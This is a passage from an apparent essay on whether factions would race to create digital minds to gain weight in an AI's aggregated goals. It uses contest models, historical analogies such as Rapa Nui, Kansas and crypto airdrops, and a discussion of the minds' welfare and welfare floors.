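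As a rough illustration, suppose digital minds multiplied at the survey's median pace and each had the welfare capacity of one human. In a base that also included 8 billion humans, they would make up about 0.01% two years after the first digital mind, 11% after five years and more than 99% after ten. At that pace, fixing the target a few years later could turn the newcomers from a negligible minority into an overwhelming majority.

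A faction that wanted more weight in an AI's goals could create minds faster. Training an AI system takes much more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trains the first qualifying mind could probably run thousands or millions of copies soon afterwards on the same chips. Participants expected companies to lead production in the first decade, mainly in the United States and China. Most groups would have to buy access from these companies or persuade a government to act for them, and they might not have time to do either in a short race.

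Governments could also slow production. When Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, setting aside whether it could work, only 8 of 65 participants thought it would be bad. But some worried that it would push development underground, or that computing power would accumulate and allow a surge in new minds when the moratorium ended.

### Would factions expect newcomers to count?

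In the United States, recent state laws point towards excluding AI from personhood. A 2022 Idaho statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, bars the state from granting personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements or inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

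*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which reviews these measures and considers them premature, counts bills in twelve states. It lists religious beliefs, child safety and the wish to hold humans responsible for harm among the main motives, and finds almost no organised opposition. Politicians in both major parties support the bills. Cody Maynard, a Republican who introduced Oklahoma's bill, said that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" (quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*). In Kentucky, the Democrat Adrielle Camuel is proposing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

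The legal position could still change. Hoel and Aguirre oppose personhood for AI but call the present situation unstable. They note that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run entirely by itself, and they expect pressure for AI rights to grow. The Regulatory Review contrasts the state laws with the view of Anthropic, an AI company that describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain".

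The survey's participants expected the public to become divided. The median participant expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist and 50% would support basic protection from harm, but only 30% would support civil rights such as self-ownership. Only a tenth of participants expected a majority to support civil rights. The median participant also thought there was a 70% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently demand such rights. These are experts' guesses about future opinion, but they suggest that factions should not count on broad support for giving new minds equal weight.

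However, laws on personhood do not determine who belongs in an extrapolation base. Infants cannot vote and people in cryonic storage have few legal rights, yet Arbital would include both. A company could count digital minds in an AI's goal without granting them legal personhood, and a ban on personhood for "artificial intelligence" might not cover a digital copy of a human. The laws are better evidence of what many politicians would accept than of what designers would do.

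### What if inclusion is merely possible?

Factions do not need to be confident that newcomers will count. Suppose they think there is a probability p that someone will build an AI with an aggregated value target and that its designers will count the new minds equally. If this does not happen, the new minds have no effect on what each faction gets. The factions pay for them in both cases, so the value they are competing for falls from V to pV. Including loyalty, a race starts if:

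p × r × V/c > n²m / (n − 1)

In the main example, p × r has to exceed 1.6%. If all new minds are loyal, a 2% chance of inclusion is enough to start a race. If V/c were ten times as high, 0.2% would be enough.

A low chance of inclusion reduces spending, unlike low loyalty. With p at 10% and full loyalty, each faction would create only 21 billion minds, like the easily satisfied factions described earlier, which also had just a tenth of V to compete for. The designers might still exclude all of these minds after the factions had created them.

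Factions may also disagree about p. If one thinks there is a 30% chance of inclusion and its rival thinks there is a 10% chance, the first will create about three times as many minds once new minds far outnumber founders. It would then get 75% of the target if newcomers did count. So a faction might gain a large advantage by betting on an outcome its rivals dismissed.

The probability of an open rule could also rise as the race went on, because designers might find it harder to ignore billions of existing minds asking to be included than minds nobody has made yet. A faction might then create minds partly to make an open rule more likely. This could backfire if people saw the new minds as an attempt to take over and demanded a closed rule.

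### Which conditions hold in late 2026?

AI systems that run on modest hardware could probably be copied quickly and cheaply. This does not yet look achievable for minds that need as much computing power as a human brain, because there are too few chips for such minds to outweigh the living population. Nobody knows whether any existing system would count, and the answer depends mainly on whether the rule requires consciousness. Nobody knows either whether trained AI systems would be loyal to the faction that created them. Exact copies of people would be more predictable in this respect, but nobody can make those yet. How long factions have depends on when the designers fix the target, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

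Factions currently have little reason to expect newcomers to count equally, so this is probably the weakest of the five conditions. But it is also the condition a race needs least, since in the main example a chance of about 2% that newcomers will count equally is enough.

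## Have real groups tried to grow when numbers brought power?

Nobody has yet created minds to gain weight in an AI's goals. But groups have competed for power through births, migration and false identities, and these cases give some idea of when and how quickly people respond to such an incentive.

### Two clans on an island

The most detailed model of a population race concerns Easter Island, also known as Rapa Nui. Economists had usually blamed the collapse of its society on short-sighted use of its forests. In the model that de la Croix and Dottori proposed instead, two clans that plan a generation ahead can ruin the island by competing in numbers. Nobody owns the crop, so the clans have to agree on how to divide it. Each generation goes through three steps:

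1. Each clan decides how many children its adults will have, taking the other clan's decision as given.
2. The children grow up and farm the land.
3. The clans bargain over the crop. If they failed to agree, they would fight, and the winner would take everything the war had not destroyed.

The clans always reach an agreement, but one that would probably win a war can demand more. If neither has any other advantage, the first clan's share of the crop is:

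share = ω/2 + (1 − ω) × N₁^μ / (N₁^μ + N₂^μ)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of young adults in the two clans, and ω is the share of the crop that a war would destroy. The last fraction is the first clan's chance of winning, given by a version of Tullock's contest formula in which μ measures how much numbers matter in battle. A clan with 60% of the fighters wins 60% of the time if μ is 1, and 69% of the time if μ is 2. If a war would destroy most of the crop, winning is worth little, so the clans split the harvest almost evenly.

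Children support their parents in old age and strengthen the clan, but raising them takes effort and they all eat from the same crop. The paper solves one simple case exactly. In this case μ is 1, war destroys nothing, children cost nothing to raise, and the crop is the same size however many people work on it. A clan then does best to choose:

children per adult = √(rival's children / own adults)

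If the rival doubles its number of children, the clan should have 41% more, because everyone's portion depends on the total population. The more children the rival has, the less each additional child reduces that portion.

When both clans respond in this way, the number of children per adult settles at the cube root of the rival's adults divided by the clan's own adults. A set of teaching notes titled *de la Croix and Dottori (2008)* applies this result to clans of 9 and 20:

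| Generation | Smaller clan | Larger clan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 15.3 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 26.8 |
| Long run | 13.4 | 13.4 | 26.8 |

The island's total population falls in this example, although the introduction to the notes describes a population explosion. Both clans approach the geometric mean of their starting sizes, √(9 × 20), so the larger clan loses its advantage. Twice the geometric mean of two numbers is never more than their sum, so the total can never rise under these assumptions.

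The island's resources, R, change from one generation to the next as follows:

next R = R × (1 + δ − δR/K − b(N₁ + N₂))

K is the largest stock of resources the island can hold (400 in the notes), δ is how fast a small stock regrows (0.08), and b is the damage each person does (0.0012). With these values, the stock settles at 239, about 60% of the maximum. It would run out only if the population stayed above δ/b, about 67 people.

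Growth requires different assumptions, such as a larger payoff to relative size. As an illustration, suppose the clans are equal and the cost of war and the importance of numbers can vary, but the other simplifications still hold. The paper's equilibrium conditions then give:

children per adult = k / (2 − k), where k = μ(1 − ω)

The population is constant if k is 1 and grows in every generation if k is between 1 and 2. If μ is 1.3 and a war would destroy a tenth of the crop, k is 1.17 and each adult has 1.41 children. Two clans of 13.4 people each would then together pass the limit of 67 within three generations. Their growth would not slow as resources ran out, because when raising children takes no resources, the clans' decisions do not depend on the size of the crop.

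The paper's simulations show a similar contrast. In the simple case, clans of 90 and 100 have 1.04 and 0.97 children per adult, and the total population stays at about 190. When μ is 1.3 and ω is 0.1, they have 1.47 and 1.36, and the total grows by 41% in one generation. Moderate risk aversion speeds up this race, to as many as 1.99 children per adult, because clans are more anxious to avoid war and the stronger one can exploit that. But if the clans are very risk-averse, their shares depend less on size and they have fewer than one child per adult.

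When raising children takes effort, the simulations end in one of three ways. If numbers matter a lot in battle and war destroys little, the clans grow until they exhaust the island. If war is very destructive and numbers matter less, they have too few children and die out. Between these extremes, the population and the forest can both last. Exhaustion is more likely when the forest regrows slowly or when farms are more productive, which makes children easier to support.

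De la Croix and Dottori use these results to explain why Tikopia, another Pacific island, kept a stable population of about 1,200 for centuries. Its fields needed constant work and its people had to store food for cyclones, so fighting would have harmed them more. The island also has razor-sharp rock that would have helped defenders, which suggests a lower μ. But nobody measured μ or the harm from fighting, and De la Croix and Dottori chose their interpretation knowing how both islands' histories were supposed to have ended. Tikopia's chiefs also preached zero population growth in a yearly ritual, so deliberate restraint may explain much of the difference.

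### Did Rapa Nui collapse?

The model's account of Rapa Nui assumes that the population peaked at over 10,000 between about 1400 and 1600, then crashed to about 3,000 by the time Europeans arrived in 1722. Most of the recent evidence contradicts this.

A severe population crash leaves traces in people's DNA for many generations, because everyone descends from the few survivors. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived after the supposed crash. The genomes suggest that the population was smallest around the time people first settled the island and grew steadily afterwards. The team also simulated population histories with crashes of different sizes. The genomes best fit a history with no crash, and did not fit any in which only 10% to 50% of the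 population survived a crash in the 1600s. A small decline would be harder to rule out.

Radiocarbon dates provide separate evidence, since a larger population usually leaves more material to date. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, compared 201 dates from Rapa Nui with four models of population growth, three of which included effects from deforestation, climate or both. All four fitted models showed steady growth and no collapse before European contact in 1722. Deforestation and drought could still have had some effect, because the sample was too small to show which model was best.

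Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, had instead found population declines before 1722, using 244 radiocarbon dates. They linked the declines to climate changes that reduced food per person. DiNapoli and colleagues argue that these declines may come from converting radiocarbon measurements into calendar years, which can create false peaks and dips. Even if the declines were real, a drier climate could have caused them without any competition between clans.

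The island may never have had 10,000 people. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, used satellite images to map the rock gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes. They found 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, compared with an earlier survey's estimate of 4.9 to 21.1. Under the most favourable assumptions, these gardens could have fed 3,901 people. When they included fish and other crops, their rough estimate for the whole island was about 3,000 people, the number that early European visitors reported. Modern building has destroyed some gardens, so the estimate may be too low. Three researchers worked on both this survey and the radiocarbon study, so the genomes are the more independent check.

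If there was no collapse, Rapa Nui is no longer an example of a population race that ended in disaster. The evidence shows little sign of a fast race either. The simulation in which the clans grew by 41% in a 20-year generation implies growth of about 1.7% a year, but the genomes fit growth below 0.3%, and the radiocarbon models put the fastest growth at about 0.8%. Clans may still have wanted more children for strategic reasons, but nobody has shown that they did.

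The model's mathematics does not depend on the island's history, and part of it could apply to digital minds. In both this model and the contest model, smaller groups have more reason to grow, and the race gets worse as power becomes more sensitive to numbers. But the models give different results in the simplest case, where influence is proportional to size. The island's population does not grow, while in the contest model, factions that can make minds cheaply create hundreds of billions of them.

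This is because each islander cares about their own portion of food, and a clan that adds members has to divide its crop among more people. A faction that wants an AI to follow its values has nothing to divide, because all its members can enjoy the same victory. The island model is therefore a better guide to factions that want resources for each member than to factions that want their values to prevail. The model also assumes that children never leave their clan, but a faction making digital minds would be unsure whether those minds would stay with it.

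### Births as a source of power

Modern censuses allow a more direct test of whether groups have more children when numbers bring power. *Strategic Fertility, Education Choices, and Conflicts in Deeply Divided Societies* (Bezin, Chabé-Ferret and de la Croix, 2024) models two groups that compete for resources through the number and education of their children. In the model, a small group gains more from growing than a large one, but if parents decide for themselves, their group's size makes no difference to how many children they have. The same problem came up in the contest model, where an individual had almost no reason to pay for a mind that would benefit a whole faction. Groups in the paper's model can solve it by supporting a religious or cultural institution that sets norms about family size, and small groups have more reason to do so.

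The paper tested the model on Indonesian censuses from 1971 to 2010, which covered about 3.2 million women aged 45 to 59 in 269 districts. It compared the number of children each woman had with her religious group's share of the local population, controlling for factors such as schooling, child mortality and whether she lived in a city. Women whose groups were in the second-lowest tenth by local share had about 4 surviving children, compared with 3.6 for women in groups of median size. Young adults in the same tenth also had about half a year more schooling. But groups in the lowest 5% had about as few children as large majorities.

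These results fit the theory but do not show that people had children to gain power. Bezin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random variation in group size, so something else about these communities could explain the difference. Apart from the smallest groups, most people in the sample were Muslims who were in the majority locally, so the main comparison is largely between smaller and larger majorities. They also argue that control of district governments became especially valuable after Indonesia decentralised in 2001, but by then even the youngest women in the sample were about 36, and most would already have had their children.

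Results from other countries were mixed. Smaller groups had more children in Malaysia, China and Senegal. Group size made little difference in Thailand. In Ethiopia and Mozambique, smaller groups had fewer children but more education. China is weak evidence because its government exempted ethnic minorities from the one-child policy, so they would have had larger families even if nobody cared about power.

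The conflict between Israelis and Palestinians is a clearer example of leaders openly treating births as a source of power. *The Politics of Demography in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (Khawaja, 2018) recalls that Yasser Arafat, who led the Palestine Liberation Organization, liked to call the womb of the Arab woman his "strongest weapon". *Protracted National Conflict and Fertility Change* (Fargues, 2000) found that encouraging births had become part of nationalism on both sides, and that political and civil institutions subsidised them. It concluded that the conflict seemed to have produced "excess fertility" in both populations. The subsidies matter because they covered some of the cost of raising children who might benefit the whole nation.

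One way to estimate the Israeli-Palestinian conflict's effect on fertility is to compare each population with similar people elsewhere. UnHerd reports that Arab women average 3.49 children in the Palestinian territories and 2.69 in Jordan, while Jewish women average 3.17 in Israel and about 1.5 in the United States and Britain. But these populations also differ in religiosity, income, government benefits and many other ways. According to *Quebec demographer surprised by Mideast conflict's effect on fertility* in The Canadian Jewish News, the demographer Anaïs Simard-Gendron spent ten years comparing Jews and Arabs inside and outside Israel's pre-1967 borders and concluded that the conflict does influence fertility. Other research, including *Modernization patterns and fertility change*, relates changes in Arab fertility to social and economic development.

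Later trends suggest that such a race need not continue. According to Palquest, Palestinian fertility in Israel fell from 4.67 children per woman at the end of the 20th century to 3.35 in 2013, as women stopped seeing large families as a way to support the national struggle. Jewish fertility rose over the same period. Khawaja reports that by 2018 the two groups inside Israel were equal at 3.1. If each side had mainly been responding to the other, Palestinian fertility should have risen as Jewish fertility did.

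Even a successful race through births would be slow. De la Croix and Dottori mention Quebec, whose population more than doubled in 40 years in the mid-19th century, which many people describe as a "revenge of the cradles" against English-speaking Canada. Doubling in 40 years means growing by about 1.7% a year. A faction with enough hardware could double its number of digital minds in the time it takes to copy a file. It would also not have to persuade millions of parents, which seems to be the main obstacle in the human cases. These studies give some evidence that groups want more members when numbers bring power, but little evidence of how far a group would go if new members were cheap to create and a small leadership could order them.

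### Settlers in Kansas and seats in Lebanon

Moving existing people is much faster than raising new ones. In 1854, the United States Congress opened Kansas Territory to settlement and let settlers decide whether to allow slavery. Antislavery New Englanders set up a company to help like-minded settlers move to Kansas. In neighbouring Missouri, supporters of slavery, including Senator David Atchison, urged people to cross the border and vote.

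A census in early 1855 counted 2,905 eligible voters in Kansas. When the territory elected its first legislature that March, people cast more than 6,300 votes, and a congressional committee later judged about 4,900 of them illegal. Missourians who went home afterwards cast most of the illegal votes. The law required voters to be residents but set no minimum length of residence, so thousands of men could claim to be residents for a day. Their votes won the election for the pro-slavery side. Its opponents set up a rival government, and dozens of people died in the violence that followed. But antislavery settlers kept arriving and eventually far outnumbered pro-slavery settlers, and Kansas joined the Union as a free state in 1861.

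The contest in Kansas resembles a population race under an open rule. Each side increased its numbers because it expected the other to do so, and organisers with money or political power got the race started. The easiest way to gain votes was to meet the letter of the membership rule for as short a time as possible. A faction could do the same with digital minds by running them only on the day someone counts them. The main difference is that Kansas drew its settlers from a limited supply of existing people who already had opinions, while factions could keep creating minds as long as they had hardware.

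Lebanon took the opposite approach and fixed each group's share of power. Its 1932 census, the last official one, recorded a small Christian majority, and from 1943 the country's leaders gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. Muslims had almost certainly become the majority by the time civil war began in 1975, but Christians kept the larger share of seats until an agreement in 1989 made the shares equal.

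Under this arrangement, having more children did not give Muslims or Christians more seats. Even so, Muslim families, especially Shia ones, continued to have more children than Christian families for decades. Poverty, rural life and less schooling for women probably explain much of this. A demographer could easily mistake such an ordinary difference in family size for a population race. But the case is not a clean test, because each community could hope that its numbers would eventually force a new agreement, as they arguably did in 1989.

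Fixed shares also did not end arguments about who belonged to the country. Lebanon denied citizenship to most Palestinian refugees, partly because they were mainly Sunni Muslims and would have changed the religious balance. Similarly, if designers gave each faction a fixed weight in an AI's goals, new minds would not directly increase a faction's weight, but they could strengthen its case for revising the shares.

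### Fake accounts in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency giveaways, known as *airdrops*, come closest to digital minds in how quickly and cheaply numbers can grow. Some projects give free tokens to accounts that have used their service. People can sell the tokens, and many tokens also carry votes on how to run the project. Anyone can open as many accounts as they like, so someone who expects an airdrop can use the service from hundreds of accounts to get more tokens. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*, in which one person pretends to be many.

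In September 2020, Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced that every account that had used it before 1 September would receive at least 400 tokens, worth over $1,000 at the time. The cut-off date had already passed, which prevented a last-minute rush because nobody could qualify by opening an account after hearing the news. Some people already had several accounts and received tokens for each, but few had created them for that purpose.

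Setting the cut-off date before the announcement worked less well for later projects, because people now expected similar giveaways. They looked for services that had not yet issued a token and used them from many accounts, in case past activity was later rewarded. Suppose that using a service enough to qualify costs $20 in fees and that there is a 10% chance of an airdrop worth $1,000. Each account then brings in $100 on average for $20, so it makes sense to open as many as possible. A date before the announcement does not exclude these accounts, because people start using them as soon as they guess that an airdrop might come.

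Later projects therefore had to search for fake accounts as well as set a date. In 2022, Hop, a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, excluded about 10,000 of the 43,000 accounts that had originally qualified for its airdrop. In 2024, LayerZero, a company with a similar service, recorded which accounts had used its network, then invited people with fake accounts to confess in return for 15% of the tokens they would otherwise have received. It then published a list of about 800,000 suspected fake accounts and offered rewards to anyone who identified more. About 1.3 million accounts eventually qualified.

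Investigators look for signs of fake accounts, such as several accounts that receive money from the same source or make the same transactions in the same order. People can avoid detection by varying these patterns, though this takes more time and money. Stricter tests also risk excluding genuine users who happen to behave alike. So nobody knows how many of the qualifying accounts were fake.

This is good evidence that people will create identities on a large scale for a reward nobody has promised them. It supports the earlier calculation that a small chance of inclusion could start a population race. It also shows how a closed rule could fail even if its cutoff date came before the rule was announced, because factions that expected such a cutoff could create minds early.

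However, a race to create accounts is easier to start than a race between factions. Whoever opens a fake account keeps the tokens, while someone who pays for a digital mind shares the benefit with everyone who has the same values. Accounts also have no wishes of their own, so they can't turn against their owner. Idle accounts use almost no computing power, and digital minds would match that only if the membership rule counted paused copies.

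## What would the race do to the welfare of the minds it creates?

Digital minds, unlike fake cryptocurrency accounts, might be able to suffer. In the main example, two factions of 4 billion people together created 492 billion minds, about 60 times the present human population. If those minds could be happy or miserable, their welfare might matter more than anything the race did to the factions.

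*Malthusian pressure* is population growth that pushes resources per head down toward the minimum needed to exist. Most writers on digital minds have discussed an economic kind, in which people keep copying digital workers until wages fall to the cost of running one. A race for weight in an AI's goals would add a political kind, in which factions create minds because each new mind increases their weight.

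### Minds that work and minds that count

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an early economic analysis, imagines a contract lawyer who is an *upload*, a copy of a human brain that runs on a computer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy already has her training, so it can start work at once. Uploads who reason this way keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest income that any of them would accept for a copy. A few such uploads are enough to lower wages this far, because one lawyer could fill much of the profession with copies of herself, and lawyers who want more money would lose their jobs.

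The uploads who multiply fastest are those who value life even when it is hard or short, and lenders would speed this up by financing copies of those people. Hanson expected uploads to give up "frills", but not to become as poor as possible. Below a certain standard of living, workers produce too little to afford even that standard.

Shulman and Bostrom likewise think wages could fall towards "machine subsistence" once natural resources run short, and that this may be too little for humans or obsolete digital minds to live on. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers the same danger for human workers, even though average wages rose through two centuries of automation.

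A faction that creates minds to gain weight in the AI's goals does not need them to do useful work, so Hanson's lower limit no longer applies. A mind too poor to concentrate would be useless as a lawyer, but it would count as much as any other mind under an open rule with equal weights.

The two kinds of pressure could also combine. Suppose a mind costs $1,000 a year to run and its weight is worth $200 a year to a faction. Employers who care only about profit would stop making copies when the yearly wage fell to $1,000. The faction would continue until the wage fell to $800, and would pay the remaining $200 itself. No worker could then live on its wages without a sponsor.

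Requiring parents to support their offspring could curb an economic population race, but it would not work for a political one. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, if new minds receive resources from a common pool, the population probably grows until resources run out, unless parents have to support their offspring with their own money. Similarly, Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload an income and allowed unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt. In a political race, factions already pay for the minds they make, but those minds' weight in the AI's goals comes from a common pool. To remove the incentive in the same way, a rule would have to take each new mind's weight from its parents' share, as in Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that people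 share their vote with their duplicates.

### Why the cheapest minds would win

Suppose two factions have few founders, and one spends twice as much on each mind as its rival. The earlier formula for unequal costs gives the more generous faction one third of the target. If V equals the cost of a trillion of the rival's minds, the generous faction makes 111 billion minds and the rival makes 222 billion. The generous faction's payoff is 0.11V, compared with 0.25V if it had spent as little per mind as its rival. Its share is also one third if both factions have the same budget and run out of money before reaching those numbers, since it can buy only half as many minds.

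Some factions would care about the minds they made. In the model, such a faction keeps spending on comfort as long as each extra dollar brings it at least a dollar of value. But if the faction can't afford all the minds it wants, an extra dollar spent on weight brings it more than a dollar of value, so it spends on comfort only when that brings at least as much. The pressure to cut comfort is therefore greatest when control of the AI is worth far more than the factions own.

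Comfort includes much of what people value. Bostrom describes a future in which competition eliminates play, art, friendship and other activities people enjoy for their own sake, because they no longer help anyone get ahead. Uploaded minds in that future would be left with constant, repetitive work. A mind that existed only to be counted could avoid the work, but its maker would have no strategic reason to give it anything else to do.

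Factions could also save money by running minds slowly. In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of brain emulations, or "ems", Hanson estimates that ems could run at speeds from a millionth to a million times that of a human, at a cost proportional to the speed. A mind at the slowest setting would experience about 32 seconds a year. At the earlier estimate of $2,000 a year for a mind that needs as much computing power as a human brain, running it this slowly would cost about a fifth of a cent a year. Hanson thinks that differences in speed would make one vote per em unworkable, but that weighting votes by speed might work. This would stop factions from gaining by slowing their minds down, but it would also favour whoever could buy the most computing power.

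A faction might also run its minds only on the day of the count, or just store them if paused minds counted. Minds have no experiences while stored, so a race to store them would affect their welfare only if somebody later ran them.

The largest savings might come from making minds simpler. If a $3 mind the size of a small language model counted as much as a $2,000 brain-sized one, a faction that made the small kind would get more than 99% of the target against a rival that made only the large kind.

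Simpler minds need not have worse lives. Shulman and Bostrom point out that human brains devote a lot of tissue to sharp vision, yet blind people are as aware as anyone else. They also consider how welfare might change with a mind's size. If welfare grows more slowly than cost, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare for the money. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be best, but a race to have the most minds would favor many small ones.

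Very simple minds might have no welfare at all. Bostrom imagines uploads buying arithmetic, language and even personal decisions from specialist firms, until competition has replaced whole minds with modules and nobody conscious is left. A rule that required consciousness would prevent factions from going that far, but they would still look for the system that met the requirement with the fewest resources, and some theories of consciousness count very simple systems as conscious. Bostrom and Shulman warn that these theories could be wrong, and think that a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation.

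The need for loyalty might limit the cuts, much as the need for productivity does in Hanson's economy. A badly treated mind might, on reflection, turn against its makers. Suppose a bare mind costs $1,000 and has a 40% chance of staying loyal, while a comfortable one costs $2,000 and has a 90% chance. Each loyal mind would then cost a faction an average of $2,500 if bare but only about $2,200 if comfortable, so treating minds well would be cheaper. This would not protect a mind whose makers had designed it never to resent them, or one that ran too briefly to form an opinion.

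### Could cheap lives be good lives?

Competition removes things that cost money, but happiness might not cost much. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans feel pleasure only sparingly because evolution favored reproduction rather than happiness. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom dulls most repeated pleasures. Engineers might be able to remove such limits from digital minds, which would also not need to age or fall ill. If a happy mind needs no more hardware than a miserable one, a faction gains nothing by making its minds miserable, and it would have a reason to make them happy if it worried about their loyalty.

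Shulman and Bostrom also suggest giving minds wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. Such wishes would be less useful in a race, because under CEV a mind adds to a faction's weight only if it wants what the faction wants. On some theories of well-being, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. If those theories are right, a mind made to want one side's victory is worse off whenever the other side gains. In an even race between opposed factions, every new mind would get only about half of what its makers designed it to want from the AI. The makers could partly compensate by also giving it easily satisfied wishes about its own life.

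Hanson has defended lives near subsistence. In *The Age of Em*, most ems work for half or more of their waking hours and can barely afford to exist. But they live in beautiful virtual surroundings, without intense hunger, pain or illness, and they remember agreeing to the purpose they were copied for. Most of them think it is good to be an em. In a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he goes further and says people should be eager for Malthusian populations of digital minds. He believes modern culture is drifting into dysfunction, with low birth rates as one result, and that the strong selection in such populations would correct this.

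In a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's reassurance that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replies that this would hardly comfort parents whose child was going to earn such a wage. Poor people seem to agree. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses surveys to show that they do not share the romantic view of life on very little. However, poor people often face hunger and disease, which software could avoid, so their answers are only indirect evidence about ems.

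Caplan also asks why an em's creators would not use pain to make it work harder. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries hardly ever hurt their workers, which suggests that pain is not very useful. Caplan objects that free workers would quit if employers tried it. He notes that Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany readily used pain on forced labourers, who could not leave.

This danger seems smaller in a political race. A faction that wants minds only for their weight in the AI's goals doesn't need them to work, and frightening them would not change what they would want on reflection, except perhaps by turning them against the faction. But Hanson's defence is also weaker in such a race. The ems in his book are skilled workers who support themselves, and the lawyer in his 1994 example agrees to a copy only if she thinks its life will be worth living. A faction would look for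 people who put its cause above their own comfort, and such people might agree to a billion copies of themselves living miserable lives if that helped their side win.

Consent is therefore a poor test of whether these lives are good. Bostrom and Shulman warn that requiring consent may fail to protect AIs as capable as human adults, because designers can engineer it or because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself and become "an enormous exploited underclass". They also argue that a mind's approval of its own existence is not enough to justify creating it if its life will probably be wretched.

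They do not object to all design of motives. In their earlier paper, they observed that a human child would have some personality even if nobody chose it, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some set of preferences. A designer might also be able to avoid inner conflict, such as guilt or suppressed desires. A commenter on Hanson's post describes a harder case, in which a person wants nothing more than to clean houses for almost no pay. The commenter thinks that letting such a person do so would not be slavery and that preventing it might be cruel, but is less sure that deliberately creating such a person would be ethical. The same question applies to creating a mind that wants only a faction's victory.

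### Would a welfare floor help?

Bostrom and Shulman want society to regulate AI reproduction so that nobody creates minds that won't have adequately good lives. They note that companies and states may lack the sympathy that most parents feel for their children. A membership rule could include a version of this *welfare floor* by counting only minds whose lives are good.

Suppose meeting the floor doubles the cost of a mind. If there are few founders, each faction makes half as many minds and spends the same amount. The race still uses up about (n − 1)/n of the prize, but half of the money now pays for better lives instead of more minds.

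The next table applies this to the two factions with 4 billion founders each, where V would originally pay for a trillion minds.

| Cost of a qualifying mind | New minds in total | Combined spending | Part spent on meeting the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 492 billion | 0.49V | 0 |
| 2 times as high | 242 billion | 0.48V | 0.24V |
| 10 times as high | 42 billion | 0.42V | 0.38V |
| 50 times as high | 2 billion | 0.10V | 0.10V |
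| 62.5 times as high or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate welfare floor for new minds would not end this race. A floor would end it only if it required so many resources per mind that even the first new mind's weight in the AI's goals would not be worth them to the faction creating it.

Equal factions would have no strategic reason to oppose a floor. If it raises costs tenfold and both factions comply, each one's payoff rises slightly, from 0.25V to 0.29V. But a faction that can make minds more cheaply than its rival would lose influence. If one pays $1,000 per mind and the other $3,000, and founders are few, the first gets 75% of the target. If the floor adds $4,000 to both costs, its share falls to 58%, because $5,000 and $7,000 are much closer in proportion.

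Whether fewer, happier minds are better is a question in population ethics. On the *total view*, the best population is the one with the most total welfare. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that this view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Someone who accepts the total view might welcome 492 billion modestly good lives and oppose a floor that cut their number to 242 billion.

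But the total view does not always favour the larger population. In this example, doubling the resources each mind requires increases total welfare if it makes each life slightly more than twice as good. If a bare life has a welfare of 1 and a comfortable one has 10, the floor raises the total from 492 billion to more than 2.4 trillion. The floor lowers the total if a comfortable life is only 1.5 times as good as a bare one.

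The Repugnant Conclusion also assumes that every life is at least barely worth living, and an open rule would not guarantee this. Factions would stop cutting what each mind gets only when further cuts would disqualify it, which could be well below the point where its life stops being worthwhile. On the total view, each additional life that was worse than nothing would be a loss. On the "asymmetric" views that Shulman and Bostrom describe, people have strong reasons not to create miserable minds, and should make large sacrifices to avoid doing so, even if they have no duty to create happy ones.

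### Checking and gaming the floor

The higher the welfare floor, the more a faction could gain by secretly ignoring it. Suppose there are few founders, and one faction obeys a floor that makes each mind take ten times the resources, while its rival makes bare minds and passes them off as comfortable ones. The cheating faction gets 91% of the target and a payoff of 0.83V, compared with 0.25V if it had obeyed the floor.

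Inspectors could reduce this advantage by refusing to count minds that fail the test. If they catch half of a cheat's minds, the cheat has to make two for each one that counts, which just cancels the gain from ignoring a floor that doubles the resources needed to make a mind. They would have to catch 90% if the floor multiplied those resources by ten. Fining a faction or taking away its other weight in the AI's goals could deter cheating with fewer inspections.

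Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to private computers, report any crime it found, and then discard its memories so that no legitimate secrets leaked. Everyone could examine its source code in advance. But they acknowledge that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. A fee to cover inspections would affect the race the same way as the floor.

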